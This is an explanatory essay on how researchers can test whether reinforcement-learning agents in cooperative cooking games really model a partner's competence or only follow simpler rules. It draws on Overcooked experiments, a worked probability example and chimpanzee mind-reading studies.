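# Testing whether trained agents model a partner's competence or rely on shortcuts

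## The question and the setting

Two cooks share a small kitchen and try to serve as many bowls of soup as they can before closing time. The jobs are preparing ingredients and serving, and the first cook decides from moment to moment which one the second cook does. The second cook is a different person every day. Some are quick at preparing and slow at serving, others the reverse, and nobody tells the first cook which. After a month, sales are good. What can an onlooker conclude from this about how well the first cook knew each partner's strengths?

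The first cook may watch each newcomer for a minute, see what they are good at and assign work to match. Or the first cook may pay no attention to the newcomer's skills and follow a rule: send them to serve when soup is ready, and send them for ingredients when the pot has room. The two methods may do about equally well with most newcomers, so good results tell us little about which one the cook is using.

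Researchers face the same puzzle with artificial agents that learn to work with others. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) simulated a two-cook kitchen, trained a program to run it as one of the cooks, and found that they could read the other cook's speed at each job from the program's memory. The trained program is the ego agent, and the other cook is its partner. Competence means how well or how fast a partner does a given job, not its goals, effort or identity. An ego agent has a partner model if its internal state carries information about the partner's lasting traits and it uses that information to choose what to do. The rule about the pot is a shortcut because it can earn the same reward in training without representing the partner's competence.

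### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward, a number that is often zero. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does. Training adjusts the policy, usually by changing the weights of a neural network, to increase the expected sum of rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives this sum as the agent's whole objective. In the kitchen, the reward arrives when a soup is served, and it is the same whether the ego agent sent the right cook to serve because of that cook's record or because the pot was full.

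Observations often give an agent only some of the relevant facts, which is called partial observability. The usual example is a robot in a maze. The kitchen is a less obvious example because the ego agent may see every tile, pot and onion but cannot directly see how fast its partner serves. It can learn this only over time, from what the partner gets done. Murphy points out that a policy based only on the current observation is then no longer the best available, and the agent needs some summary of the past.

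A recurrent network has a memory called the hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step from the previous value and the new observation: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$. The action depends on $h_t$, so anything from earlier steps that affects behaviour has to pass through it. A feed-forward policy has no such memory and chooses its action from the present observation alone. It could follow the pot rule, but it could judge a partner by how long the last three deliveries took only if the kitchen itself held some trace of them.

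A recurrent agent can remember what it observed without having learned what to remember. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) left the recurrent part of their networks at its random starting weights and trained only the layers around it. The frozen networks still supported recall over hundreds of steps, and on most tasks the agents did about as well as fully trained ones. A hidden state can therefore hold traces of what a partner did just because it holds traces of everything the agent observed. Finding such traces is weak evidence that training produced anything specific to partners.

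### Whom the agent trains with

The simplest partner for an agent in training is a copy of itself. This method, called self-play, has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft, but it works less well when the players share a goal, because it doesn't prepare the agent for a human partner's mistakes. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for a strong opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human blunders. In the cooperative game, the agent counts on the human to make the best move and expects 8 points, but both players get 1 when the human blunders.

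Self-play also produces conventions, arbitrary joint habits that work only with partners who share them. In one kitchen with two pots, Carroll and colleagues observed that self-play agents used only the top pot, but their human partners used both. An agent would wait for the human to deliver a soup from the top pot while the human was filling the bottom one.

The usual remedy is to train the ego agent with a population of partners, which *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes as a dominant approach. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a recent example in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained partners separately by self-play, each from a different random start. They then took six of these partners and kept copies from early, middle and late in each one's training, so that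 the population included weak partners as well as experts. Finally, they froze all the copies and trained a new agent to cooperate with whichever one it was paired with.

In symbols, let $J(\pi, \rho)$ be the total reward that a team can expect when the ego agent follows policy $\pi$ and the partner follows policy $\rho$. Self-play looks for the $\pi$ that maximises $J(\pi, \pi)$. Population training looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

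$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho \sim P}\,[\,J(\pi, \rho)\,],$$

the average over partners drawn from the population $P$. This average is all that training acts on. If a policy that tracks each partner's competence and a policy that watches the pot reach the same average, training has no reason to prefer either. So the way an agent was trained cannot settle which of the two it became, and somebody has to test it.

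### Two neighbouring fields

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that can cooperate with unfamiliar partners without prior coordination. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces it to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken and a formal definition by Stone and colleagues in 2010. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, list three assumptions: the agents have had no chance to agree on roles or signals, the learner cannot change its partners' policies, and everyone shares a common objective. Their running example is a pick-up football match among strangers. The two-cook kitchen departs slightly from the second assumption because one cook gives orders, but the partner still carries them out at its own speed and in its own way. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), most ad hoc teamwork studies have varied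 only the partners' style of play, and only some recent ones have varied what partners are able to do.

Opponent modelling is the study of how an agent can infer another agent's goals, beliefs and next actions from its behaviour. "Agent modelling" is the broader term, since "opponent" suits games in which interests conflict. Mirsky and colleagues treat it as useful for ad hoc teamwork but separate from it, and either can occur without the other. A poker program may model a player with whom it never cooperates, and a robot may cooperate with strangers through habits that suit nearly all of them. In most of this research the designers build the model in, typically as an extra part of the network that they train to predict the other agent. It is harder to judge whether an agent models its partner when, like the one in the kitchen, it has only a general-purpose memory and a reward.

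### The game of Overcooked

Much of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* built by Carroll and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use it to study cooperation with new partners. Two cooks move around a kitchen laid out on a grid, with an unlimited supply of onions and dishes. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving hatch. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. A cook has six actions: moving in each of four directions, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing.

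Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten agents by self-play in each of five standard kitchens, which pose different problems. They compared each agent's score with the partner it trained with to its score in cross-play, where it was paired with an agent from a separate training run. They then repeated the training but started episodes from a wide range of situations, which they had collected by pairing the ten agents with one another. Each agent still learned only by playing with itself.

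| Kitchen | What makes it hard | Own partner | Cross-play | Cross-play after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Cooks collide in a tight space | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for a different part of the work | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | Cooks must get past each other on a narrow loop | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a dish alone | 199 | 138 | 193 |
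| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them round | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In the last three kitchens, teams lost between a third and two thirds of their score when an agent played with a stranger, and training from varied starting positions recovered most of the loss. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the agents had been failing mainly because a new partner led them into situations they had never seen, and much less because their conventions clashed. The agents became far better at working with strangers without ever training beside a different policy, so better scores with strangers need not come from a partner model.

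The standard game is also poorly suited to testing whether agents model competence, because its rules don't make one partner more capable than another. Researchers have to add differences in ability. Zhang and colleagues did this with their half-trained partners. Mon-Williams and colleagues set how often each partner could act on each job, and gave the ego agent one extra action that switches the partner from one job to the other.

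Differences in partner competence make scores harder to interpret. *JaxAHT* (2026), which introduces a software library for ad hoc teamwork, warns that a low team score may reflect a weak partner rather than a poor agent under test. It therefore divides each score by an estimate of the highest score any agent could earn with the same partner.

### Why the difference matters

A shortcut works as long as the conditions that made it useful still hold. Suppose an agent learned the pot rule with partners who could all serve at a tolerable pace, and is then paired with one who can hardly serve at all. An agent following the rule would still send this partner to the hatch each time a soup is ready, and the soups would go cold. An agent that tracked competence might notice the problem and serve the soups itself.

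Outside a game, relying on a shortcut can have more serious consequences. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) describes a warehouse in which an operator controls one robot among several. Some of the others slow down to avoid crashes, and some drive recklessly to meet a quota. The operator wants the robot to go faster near the cautious ones and take more care near the reckless ones. Suppose training yields a robot that does this, but every cautious robot in training also happened to be slow. The trained robot's behaviour may depend on signs of caution, or only on speed. Nobody can tell which until it meets a slow robot that does not give way.

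By then the designer's beliefs matter, because a designer who thinks the robot models its neighbours will expect it to cope with new mixtures of traits, and will see little need to test for them or fit a safeguard. Good scores make this mistake more likely. In Cramped Room, playing with a stranger lowered the team's score by only two points. But Gessler and colleagues tested the agents that Carroll's group had put online (not the ones in the table) and found that a person could get them stuck in the same kitchen by leaving plates on several counters. The agents stood in corners or repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down.

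The opposite mistake, wrongly assuming that an agent has no partner model, can also hurt performance. A designer who makes it may add a component to supply one, and *JaxAHT* reports that on a small version of the card game Hanabi, agents with such components scored markedly lower than agents without them.

### The kinds of test

Researchers have several kinds of experiment for telling a partner model from a shortcut, ranging from checks on the task itself to checks inside the network. Each can rule out a different explanation of a good score, but no single experiment rules out every possible shortcut.

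1. Choose a task in which the best action depends on the partner's competence. This rules out a fixed routine that suits everybody.
2. Train comparison agents on the same task, such as one without memory and an oracle agent, which receives the partner's true traits as an input. If the memoryless agent does clearly worse, the present state of the kitchen was not enough.
3. Pair the agent with held-out partners, whose policies or traits played no part in training. Success rules out a memorised reply to each training partner.
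4. Swap the partner and keep the rest of the situation fixed. If behaviour changes, the state of the kitchen alone cannot be the cause.
5. Train a probe, a small classifier or regression that reads a variable from hidden states. If it can recover competence in new episodes, the information is not missing, though it may sit there unused.
6. Intervene on the hidden state, by changing it deliberately, and watch what the agent does. If its choices shift as the altered competence would predict, the information is not idle.

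## What counts as modelling competence, and which simpler rules look the same

Before running any of these tests, a researcher has to decide what counts as a partner model. Philosophers who study representation in brains and machines have split the idea into conditions that an experimenter can check separately.

### Four criteria

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* says that a pattern of activity inside a language-processing program represents a property, such as whether a noun is singular, if it meets three conditions. The pattern carries information about the property, the program uses that information to do its task, and the pattern could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property. In the kitchen, the pattern is the hidden state and the property is the partner's competence at a job.

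Information is the easiest condition to meet. Harding requires only that a probe can learn to read the property from some examples and then read it correctly from new ones. But the probe may be reading something else that correlates with the property. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recall their earlier tests of probes that seemed to read whether a language model took a statement to be true. The original data had no negated sentences. When they added some, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. Similarly, if every fast server in training also walked clockwise round the kitchen, a probe for serving speed might be reading direction instead.

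To check whether an agent uses information about its partner's competence, an experimenter removes that information, leaves the rest of the state alone and checks whether performance drops. Harding adds that performance must get worse in the expected way. Suppose a program continues the words "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the experimenter removes the information that the subject is singular, the two probabilities should become about equal. If the program switches to "was" instead, the experimenter has disturbed something other than number. Similarly, a cook that loses information about its partner's competence should assign jobs less well but still be able to avoid the counters.

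The third condition is that the state can be wrong. If a good server drops the first two dishes, an agent with a partner model should come to treat them as a poor server and assign them to prepare instead. If an experimenter then corrects the hidden state, the assignment should improve. Herrmann and Levinstein call this condition redundant for their purposes, since anything that represents truth can mark a false claim as true. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops it, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Both objections are about how to define a representation. The condition is still useful for detecting shortcuts, because they lead to different mistakes than a partner model does. An unlucky start with a partner will mislead an agent that models the partner, but not one that only watches the pot.

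The fourth criterion is that the same state should affect more than one decision. This resembles Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement, that one way of reading a model's beliefs should work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. An estimate of how fast a partner serves should affect whether the agent sends them to serve, how long it waits before taking over and whether it starts another soup. If a state affects only one of these choices, it may just trigger that choice without representing the partner's speed. Herrmann and Levinstein treat their requirements as matters of degree, and these four criteria are too.

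### Competence, effort, goals and identity

A partner who delivers few soups may be bad at serving, making little effort, or pursuing a goal of their own. An agent could respond sensibly in all three cases while representing only that few soups arrive.

People can tell ability from effort, at least in simple cases. *Collaborative Decision Making Is Grounded in Representations of Other People's Competence* (Xiang, Vélez and Gershman, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants watched pairs of contestants try to lift a heavy box. A contestant of strength 5 could lift it with full effort, and a contestant of strength 10 with half. Each contestant tried alone for \$10 and again for \$20, and then the two tried together for \$20 each. A contestant who failed for \$10 and succeeded for \$20 was presumably strong enough both times. Participants rated the contestants' strength after every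 attempt, and also their effort after each successful lift.

Zimmerman (2025), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Xiang, Vélez & Gershman (2023, JEP:G)*, repeated the study with 50 new participants. When both contestants had failed both solo attempts, participants still gave them a 43% chance of lifting the box together. They also gave higher chances to pairs with more individual successes. Only one of the three models Zimmerman compared predicted both patterns. In that model, contestants decide how hard to try based on their own strength and their partner's. Across their three experiments, Xiang, Vélez and Gershman found that one account of competence and effort fitted people's predictions of success, their choice of incentives and their choice of whom to recruit. The fourth criterion requires this kind of range.

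The box experiment can separate strength from effort because the reward changes while the contestant stays the same. The Overcooked study by Mon-Williams and colleagues had no such contrast, so a cook who acts on one step in five looks the same whether it is unable or unwilling to act more often. If the ego agent tracks anything there, "pace at each job" describes it as well as "competence" does. An experimenter can test for a separate goal more directly by ordering the partner to serve and timing how long it takes once it starts.

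Competence does not have to be permanent either. *Optimizing competence in the service of collaboration* starts from the fact that people get better at jobs they do often, so a team may do well to train a faster learner instead of simply using whoever is best today. A trait is lasting enough for a partner model if it stays stable over the period in which the agent has to choose.

An agent can know exactly which partner it has without estimating what that partner can do. Recognizing the partner is one of several ways to succeed without modelling competence.

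### Five rival rules

- Under a fixed convention, the agent gives every partner the same job. This is good enough if all the training partners can cope with it.
- The agent may react to the visible state of the task, like the cook who watches the pot. That state can include traces of the partner's work, such as soups left standing on the counter.
- Win-stay, lose-shift means keeping the partner on the same job after a success and changing the job after a failure.
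- The agent may keep a running success rate for each job. The rate belongs to "serving" or "preparing" and not to whoever is doing it.
- The agent may recognise a partner from training, perhaps by the way it moves, and produce the reply that worked with that partner.

How much each of these can earn depends on the task. A small example makes it possible to calculate.

### Two types of partner

Suppose there are two equally common types of partner. Type 1 partners succeed at preparing with probability 0.8 and at serving with probability 0.2. For type 2 partners, these probabilities are reversed. The ego agent assigns a job, sees whether the partner succeeds, and assigns again. It earns one point for each success.

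Let $q$ be the probability that the partner is doing the job that suits it. The expected success rate is then

$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.$$

A fixed assignment suits half of the partners, so $q = 0.5$ and the rule earns 0.50 on average. An oracle agent is told each partner's type, so $q = 1$ and it earns 0.80.

With win-stay, lose-shift, the first assignment is a guess. If it is right, the partner succeeds with probability 0.8 and keeps the job. If it is wrong, the partner fails with probability 0.8 and moves to the job that suits it. Either way, the partner is in the right job next time with probability 0.8. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so from the second assignment on, $q$ stays at 0.8 and the rule earns $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.68$.

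A Bayesian observer knows that the two types exist and updates the odds between them after every outcome. Success at preparing is four times as likely from a type 1 partner as from a type 2 partner (0.8 against 0.2), and so is failure at serving. Each outcome therefore multiplies the odds by four in favour of one type, and it favours the true type with probability 0.8 whichever job the partner was doing. After three outcomes the observer goes with the majority, which is right with probability

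$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

That gives an expected success rate of $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.896 \approx 0.74$. The rate rises to about 0.79 after eleven outcomes and keeps approaching the oracle's 0.80. Since both jobs are equally informative, the observer never has to give up a likely success to learn something.

An agent can track the success rate for each job in two ways. If it carries the rates over from one partner to the next, they average over both partner types, and the rule does little better than 0.50 with a new partner. If it resets the rates for each new partner and counts an untried job as one half, it makes the same choices as the Bayesian observer after three outcomes, except when all three were failures. Then both rates are zero and the agent has to choose at random, while the Bayesian observer chooses the job that has failed once over the job that has failed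 twice. This happens with 8% of partners and lowers the expected success rate to 0.72.

| Rule | What the agent must remember | Success at the fourth assignment | After ten successes at preparing and one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed assignment | Nothing | 0.50 | Same job as always |
| Reacting to the kitchen | Nothing | 0.50, if the kitchen holds no trace of the partner's work | Whatever the pot requires |
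| Success rates carried over between partners | Two rates | About 0.50 | Depends mostly on earlier partners |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Last job and its outcome | 0.68 | Moves the partner to serving |
| Success rates cleared for each partner | Two rates | 0.72 | Keeps the partner preparing |
| Bayesian observer | The balance of evidence between the types | 0.74 | Keeps the partner preparing |
| Recognising a memorised partner | A reply for each training partner | 0.80 with partners from training | Keeps the partner preparing |
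| Oracle agent | Nothing, since it is told the type | 0.80 | Keeps the partner preparing |

In the last column, a single trial distinguishes win-stay, lose-shift from the Bayesian observer. After ten successes at preparing and one failure, successes outnumber failures by nine, so the evidence favours type 1 by odds of $4^9$, about 262,000 to 1. The Bayesian observer leaves the partner where it is and expects it to succeed with probability 0.8. Win-stay, lose-shift moves the partner to serving, where a type 1 partner succeeds with probability 0.2. An observer who expects partners to change could also move the partner after that one failure, but only if it thought the partner's strengths reversed at roughly one assignment in six or more often. The long record that keeps the Bayesian observer from moving the partner after one failure also makes it slow to adjust if somebody replaces the partner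 without warning.

An agent that recognises a memorised partner scores as high as the oracle from the first assignment. No agent that learns only from outcomes can do this, because it has to guess at first and can expect at most 0.68 at the second assignment. A score above the Bayesian observer's is therefore a warning sign, because the agent must be getting information from something other than the partner's successes and failures, most likely a habit that identifies the partner. The agent would lose this advantage with an unfamiliar partner that lacked the habit.

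### Is a success rate already a model of competence?

In the example, an agent that resets its success rates for each new partner scores within two hundredths of the Bayesian observer. It also meets the criteria fairly well. The rates carry information about how well the partner does each job, which is what competence means here. The agent uses them to assign work, and a run of bad luck will mislead it.

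One of three objections to calling this a competence model is that it ignores how much evidence each rate is based on. Suppose an experimenter arranges for a partner to succeed in nine of ten attempts at preparing and then in its only attempt at serving. The raw rates are 0.9 and 1.0, so the agent sends the partner to serve. The Bayesian observer's odds are $4^7$, about 16,000 to 1, in favour of type 1, so it sends the partner to prepare.

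Another objection is that the success rates for different jobs are unrelated. After the partner fails once at serving, the Bayesian observer raises the partner's expected success rate at preparing from 0.50 to 0.68, while the agent with separate rates leaves it at 0.50. If the ego agent could do the preparing itself with a success rate of 0.6, the Bayesian observer would delegate the job and the agent with separate rates would keep it.

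The model still estimates competence, although these two objections show that it does so crudely. Keeping the rates separate would even be correct in a population where skill at one job was unrelated to skill at the other.

The more serious objection is that the rates are tied to the task. If serving goes badly because a counter blocks the way to the hatch, the serving rate falls just as it would with a slow partner. The agent has a minimal model of its partner's competence if it keeps using the same rates when that partner moves to a different kitchen, and starts fresh rates for a newcomer in the old one. If it applies the old rates to whoever works in the old kitchen, it has a model of the task. In training, an agent often has one partner and one kitchen for a whole episode and starts the next episode with a blank hidden state. Both kinds of model then produce the same behaviour, so a tester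 has to change the partner or the kitchen mid-episode to tell them apart.

Even win-stay, lose-shift passes the first three criteria in a weak form. The last job and its outcome indicate the partner's true type 80% of the time, the agent uses them, and an unlucky failure misleads it. In effect, the agent has a partner model with a memory of one event. It would be odd to call that knowledge of a lasting trait, so the information criterion should require the hidden state to hold more information about the partner than the last job and its outcome provide. In the example, a probe that identified the partner's type with 80% accuracy would not be evidence of anything beyond win-stay, lose-shift.

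When the rival rules are precise enough to predict individual choices, a researcher can also fit each one to behaviour and compare how well they fit. In *Who knows what?*, Mercier, Morin and colleagues did this with human participants. They reanalysed data from 848 people, who each learned that someone had answered one trivia question correctly and then predicted whether that person could answer 14 others on the same theme. A Bayesian model treated the correct answer as noisy evidence of the person's general level of knowledge. One simpler rule assumed only that this level was at least equal to the question's difficulty, and another placed it a fixed distance above that difficulty. The Bayesian model explained 90% of the variation in people's average predictions, and the simpler rules explained 59% and 39%.

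This is good evidence that people weigh what they see against what they already expect. It is weaker evidence that they model competence rather than something else, because both losing rules also estimated how much the person knew. In this kind of comparison, researchers can only choose among the rules they thought to include.

### The same dispute about chimpanzees

Animal researchers have long argued about a similar problem. For example, a low-ranking chimpanzee may leave food alone when a dominant rival is facing the food. The chimpanzee may understand that the rival sees the food, which is called mind-reading. Or it may have learned that rivals go for food when nothing stands between the food and their eyes, which is called behaviour-reading. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that behaviour-reading could explain the experimental results that others took as evidence of mind-reading.

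The philosopher Robert Lurz generalised this difficulty as the "logical problem". An animal can only work out what another one sees from observable cues, such as the direction of its eyes. So whenever a researcher proposes that the animal infers a mental state from the cues and uses it to predict behaviour, a sceptic can instead propose that the animal predicts the behaviour directly from the cues. According to a review of Lurz's book *Mindreading Animals*, Lurz held that this problem applied to all the methods then in use. To solve it, Lurz proposed testing animals in situations where things look different from how they are.

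Cecilia Heyes suggested a solution in 1998, which Povinelli and Vonk later refined. *The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) describes the design. An animal tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look the same from the outside except for the colour of their rims. It can see through one pair but not the other. Two people then put on one pair each, and the animal can beg for food from either of them. It has never watched anybody else wear the goggles, so it has had no chance to learn how people behave in them. If it prefers the person who can see, it must be drawing on its own experience.

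Karg and colleagues ran two experiments on this principle. In the first, 25 chimpanzees looked at objects through a mask that was either opaque or see-through. An experimenter then held up a mask that looked the same and turned towards a toy. The chimpanzees looked at the correct side in about 60% of trials whichever mask they had experienced. In the second experiment, 18 chimpanzees could steal food from boxes while a person sat opposite. Two kinds of lid looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side when closed, but the person could see through one of them. The chimpanzees had looked through that kind of lid when it was open, and they took account of this when choosing which box to steal from.

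The chimpanzees applied what they had learned when stealing but not when following someone's gaze, and Karg and colleagues suggest that gaze-following may be too automatic to depend on it. Under the fourth criterion, then, a state's effect on several decisions counts in favour of a model, but its failure to affect a single decision is only weak evidence against one.

Later work combined the goggles idea with a false-belief test, in which an animal has to expect someone to act on a belief that the animal can see is wrong. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) discusses an earlier study in which great apes passed such a test, as measured by where they looked before the person acted. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano et al., 2019), apes first experienced a new barrier that was see-through for some and opaque for others. They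 then watched a film in which an actor saw someone hide an object. The actor went behind the barrier, and the object moved while the actor was there. Apes that had found the barrier opaque looked towards the place where the actor had last seen the object. Every ape watched the same film, so no cue in the actor's behaviour can explain the difference between the groups.

A sceptic could still reply that the apes may have learned what they themselves could and could not do behind the barrier, and expected the same of the actor, without any notion of seeing. Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, argues that such replies get more credit than they deserve. In Halina's view, the experiments are severe tests of mind-reading, because the hypothesis would probably have failed them if it were false, but they have not tested the behaviour-reading alternatives in the same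 way. To weaken the evidence, sceptics would have to identify an actual confound in the experiments. The rules in the two-type example come closer to meeting this standard than a general suspicion of shortcuts does, because each rule yields a definite prediction that could turn out to be false.

*Snipping or Editing?* describes another approach, from the philosopher Elliott Sober. In one experiment, chimpanzees could steal food from a competitor through an opaque or a transparent tunnel, and in another through a quiet or a noisy trapdoor. They mostly chose the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor. Two separate habits could explain this, one about lines of sight and one about noise, but then success on one task would give no reason to expect success on the other. If the chimpanzees were thinking about what the competitor could perceive, those that did well on one task should also do well on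 the other. The same comparison would work with trained agents, by checking across many training runs whether those that assign jobs well also stop waiting and take over at the right time.

The logical problem is milder for competence than for belief. What a rival sees differs from where its eyes point, but a partner's competence at serving is little more than how well it serves over time. A rule that responds to a partner's own record at each job is therefore close to what any competence model would have to contain, so there is little point in treating it as a competing explanation. The shortcuts to exclude are those that depend on something else, such as the contents of the pot, the latest outcome or the way a familiar partner walks.

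## Choosing a task in which a partner model pays

Suppose every partner in the two-type example were better at preparing than at serving, some by a wide margin and others by a narrow one. The best policy would be to send every partner to prepare. An agent that measured each partner's skill perfectly would score no higher than one that ignored skill, and if an experimenter raised or lowered its estimate of a partner's skill, it would still send the partner to prepare. The choice of task therefore comes before any test of the agent, because when one policy is best for every partner, the agent has no use for a partner model and no experiment can find one in use.

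A suitable task has at least two partners who require different actions from the agent in the same visible situation. Otherwise, the agent can ignore its partner, either because the same action is best whoever the partner is or because the visible situation is enough to determine the best action.

A researcher can estimate how much is at stake before training anything complicated. With $J(\pi, \rho)$ again standing for the team's expected reward, the most that knowing the partner could add is

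$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho \sim P}\Big[\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \rho)\Big] - \max_{\mu}\, \mathbb{E}_{\rho \sim P}\big[J(\mu, \rho)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward of an oracle agent, and the second is that of the best memoryless policy $\mu$. In the two-type example they are 0.80 and 0.50 per assignment, so the difference is 0.30. This difference depends heavily on the mix of partners. If 95% of partners are type 1, an agent that sends every partner to prepare gets an average reward of $0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.77$, and knowing the partner can add at most 0.03. The agent would then have very little incentive to learn about partners during training.

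### Which facts about a partner matter

A driver needs to know which side of the road other drivers keep to, but not where they are going. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, turned this observation into a definition. For each partner policy $\rho$, they take the set of best responses, $\mathrm{BR}(\rho) = \arg\max_\pi J(\pi, \rho)$. Two partners are strategically equivalent if these sets are identical:

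$$\rho \sim \rho' \iff \mathrm{BR}(\rho) = \mathrm{BR}(\rho').$$

To play as well as possible, an agent needs to know only which class of equivalent partners it is dealing with. The smallest example given is a game in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The row player can ignore the difference between C and E, since A is the best reply to both. If the column player chooses at random, the row player only needs to know whether D comes up less than, more than or exactly half the time.

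When the definition is applied to competence, the relevant trait depends on what the ego agent can do. Suppose one partner succeeds at preparing 90% of the time and at serving 30% of the time, while another succeeds 50% and 10% of the time. If the ego agent only chooses the partner's job, it should assign either partner to prepare, so the two are equivalent for its choice even though the team does better with the first. An agent that always chooses correctly might therefore hold no information about which partner it has, and a probe for overall skill would wrongly count against it. If the ego agent can also prepare, with a 70% success rate, it should delegate preparing to the first partner but not to the second, so overall skill becomes relevant.

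Partners from different classes may still share a best response. A column player who chooses D exactly half the time is in a class of its own, because A and B are equally good replies. But A is also the best reply to a partner who always plays C, so an agent that always played A would be playing a best response to both partners. A test of partner modelling therefore needs partners who share no best response.

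Lauffer and colleagues computed the classes exactly for some very short versions of Overcooked. In one kitchen, two cooks have seven time steps to make a soup, and the onion must go into the pot one step after the tomato. When the cooks can see each other, there are two classes of partner, which differ in who fetches which vegetable. When the pot blocks the view, there are six, because a cook also has to know whether the partner plans for the tomato to go in at step 4, 5 or 6.

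In their version of Coordination Ring, the kitchen with a narrow loop, there was only one class. Partners could go round either way, fetch either vegetable and use either pot, and a cook could always respond by watching them, without knowing anything in advance. Yet agents that Gessler and colleagues trained by self-play in the standard Coordination Ring lost more than half their score with unfamiliar partners. A poor score with unfamiliar partners therefore doesn't prove that a task requires knowledge of the partner.

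Gessler and colleagues also built a toy game that shows this clearly. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses a button, which lights one of several numbered bulbs. Bob has to guess the animal from the bulb, and whether its number is odd or even always reveals the answer. Ten pairs trained by self-play did badly when the researchers mixed them, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every Alice from those pairs. A single policy was therefore best for all the partners, and the original agents had failed to find it.

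For Coordination Ring, Lauffer and colleagues compared only partners who themselves play optimally, so their result doesn't cover slow or clumsy ones. Adding partners of unequal ability may well create relevant differences in a kitchen that had none before.

### What near-best play requires of memory

If two partners call for different actions in the same visible situation, an agent that does well with both must remember something that distinguishes them. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove this in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* and calculate how much the agent's memory must differ between the two partners.

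Their theorem concerns an agent that acts in one of several "domains" without knowing which. The domain stays the same for a whole episode and determines how the situation changes after each action. A partner with a fixed policy counts as a domain because, for the ego agent, the partner is part of what determines the kitchen's next state. This holds only if the partner acts solely on what is visible. A partner who gets tired, for example, would count only if the ego agent could see how tired it was.

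The agent's memory $M_t$ can be any summary of what it has observed and done, including what it observes now, and the agent chooses its action from $M_t$ alone. For a given pair of partners, the theorem assumes that:

- with either partner, every policy close enough to the best one reaches a particular visible situation with probability at least $r$, at some fixed time no later than $T$;
- in that situation, the good actions with one partner and the good actions with the other have no overlap, and each good action is worth at least $g$ more than any action that is not good.

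In a kitchen, the shared situation might be a finished soup in the pot and a partner standing idle. The ego agent should send the partner to the hatch if the partner serves quickly, but take the soup itself if the partner is very bad at serving.

Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, the amount by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay, and let $\varepsilon$ be the agent's largest regret with any partner. If

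$$\varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{2}\, r\, \gamma^{T} g,$$

the agent's memory in the shared situation must have a different distribution with each partner. The theorem measures the difference by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the agent reaches the situation at time $t_1$ with one partner and $t_2$ with the other, then

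$$\mathrm{TV} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{r\gamma^{t_1} g} - \frac{\varepsilon}{r\gamma^{t_2} g}.$$

The proof starts from the fact that each bad action in the shared situation loses the agent at least $g$, discounted to the start of the episode. Since the agent's total loss is at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of a bad action with the first partner is at most $\varepsilon / (r\gamma^{t_1} g)$, and a similar bound holds for the second. The agent therefore nearly always picks from one set of actions with the first partner and from a separate set with the second. Its choice depends only on its memory, so its memories with the two partners must differ at least as much as its choices do.

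For example, suppose the agent reaches the situation with probability 0.9 at step 50, the discount factor is 0.99, and the value gap is 1. Since $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$, the threshold is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.9 \times 0.605 \approx 0.27$. An agent with a regret of 0.1 is well below this threshold. Each of the two fractions is then $0.1/0.545 \approx 0.18$, so the memory distributions differ by at least about 0.63. If the two partners are equally likely, the best possible rule for identifying the partner from one memory state is correct at least about 82% of the time.

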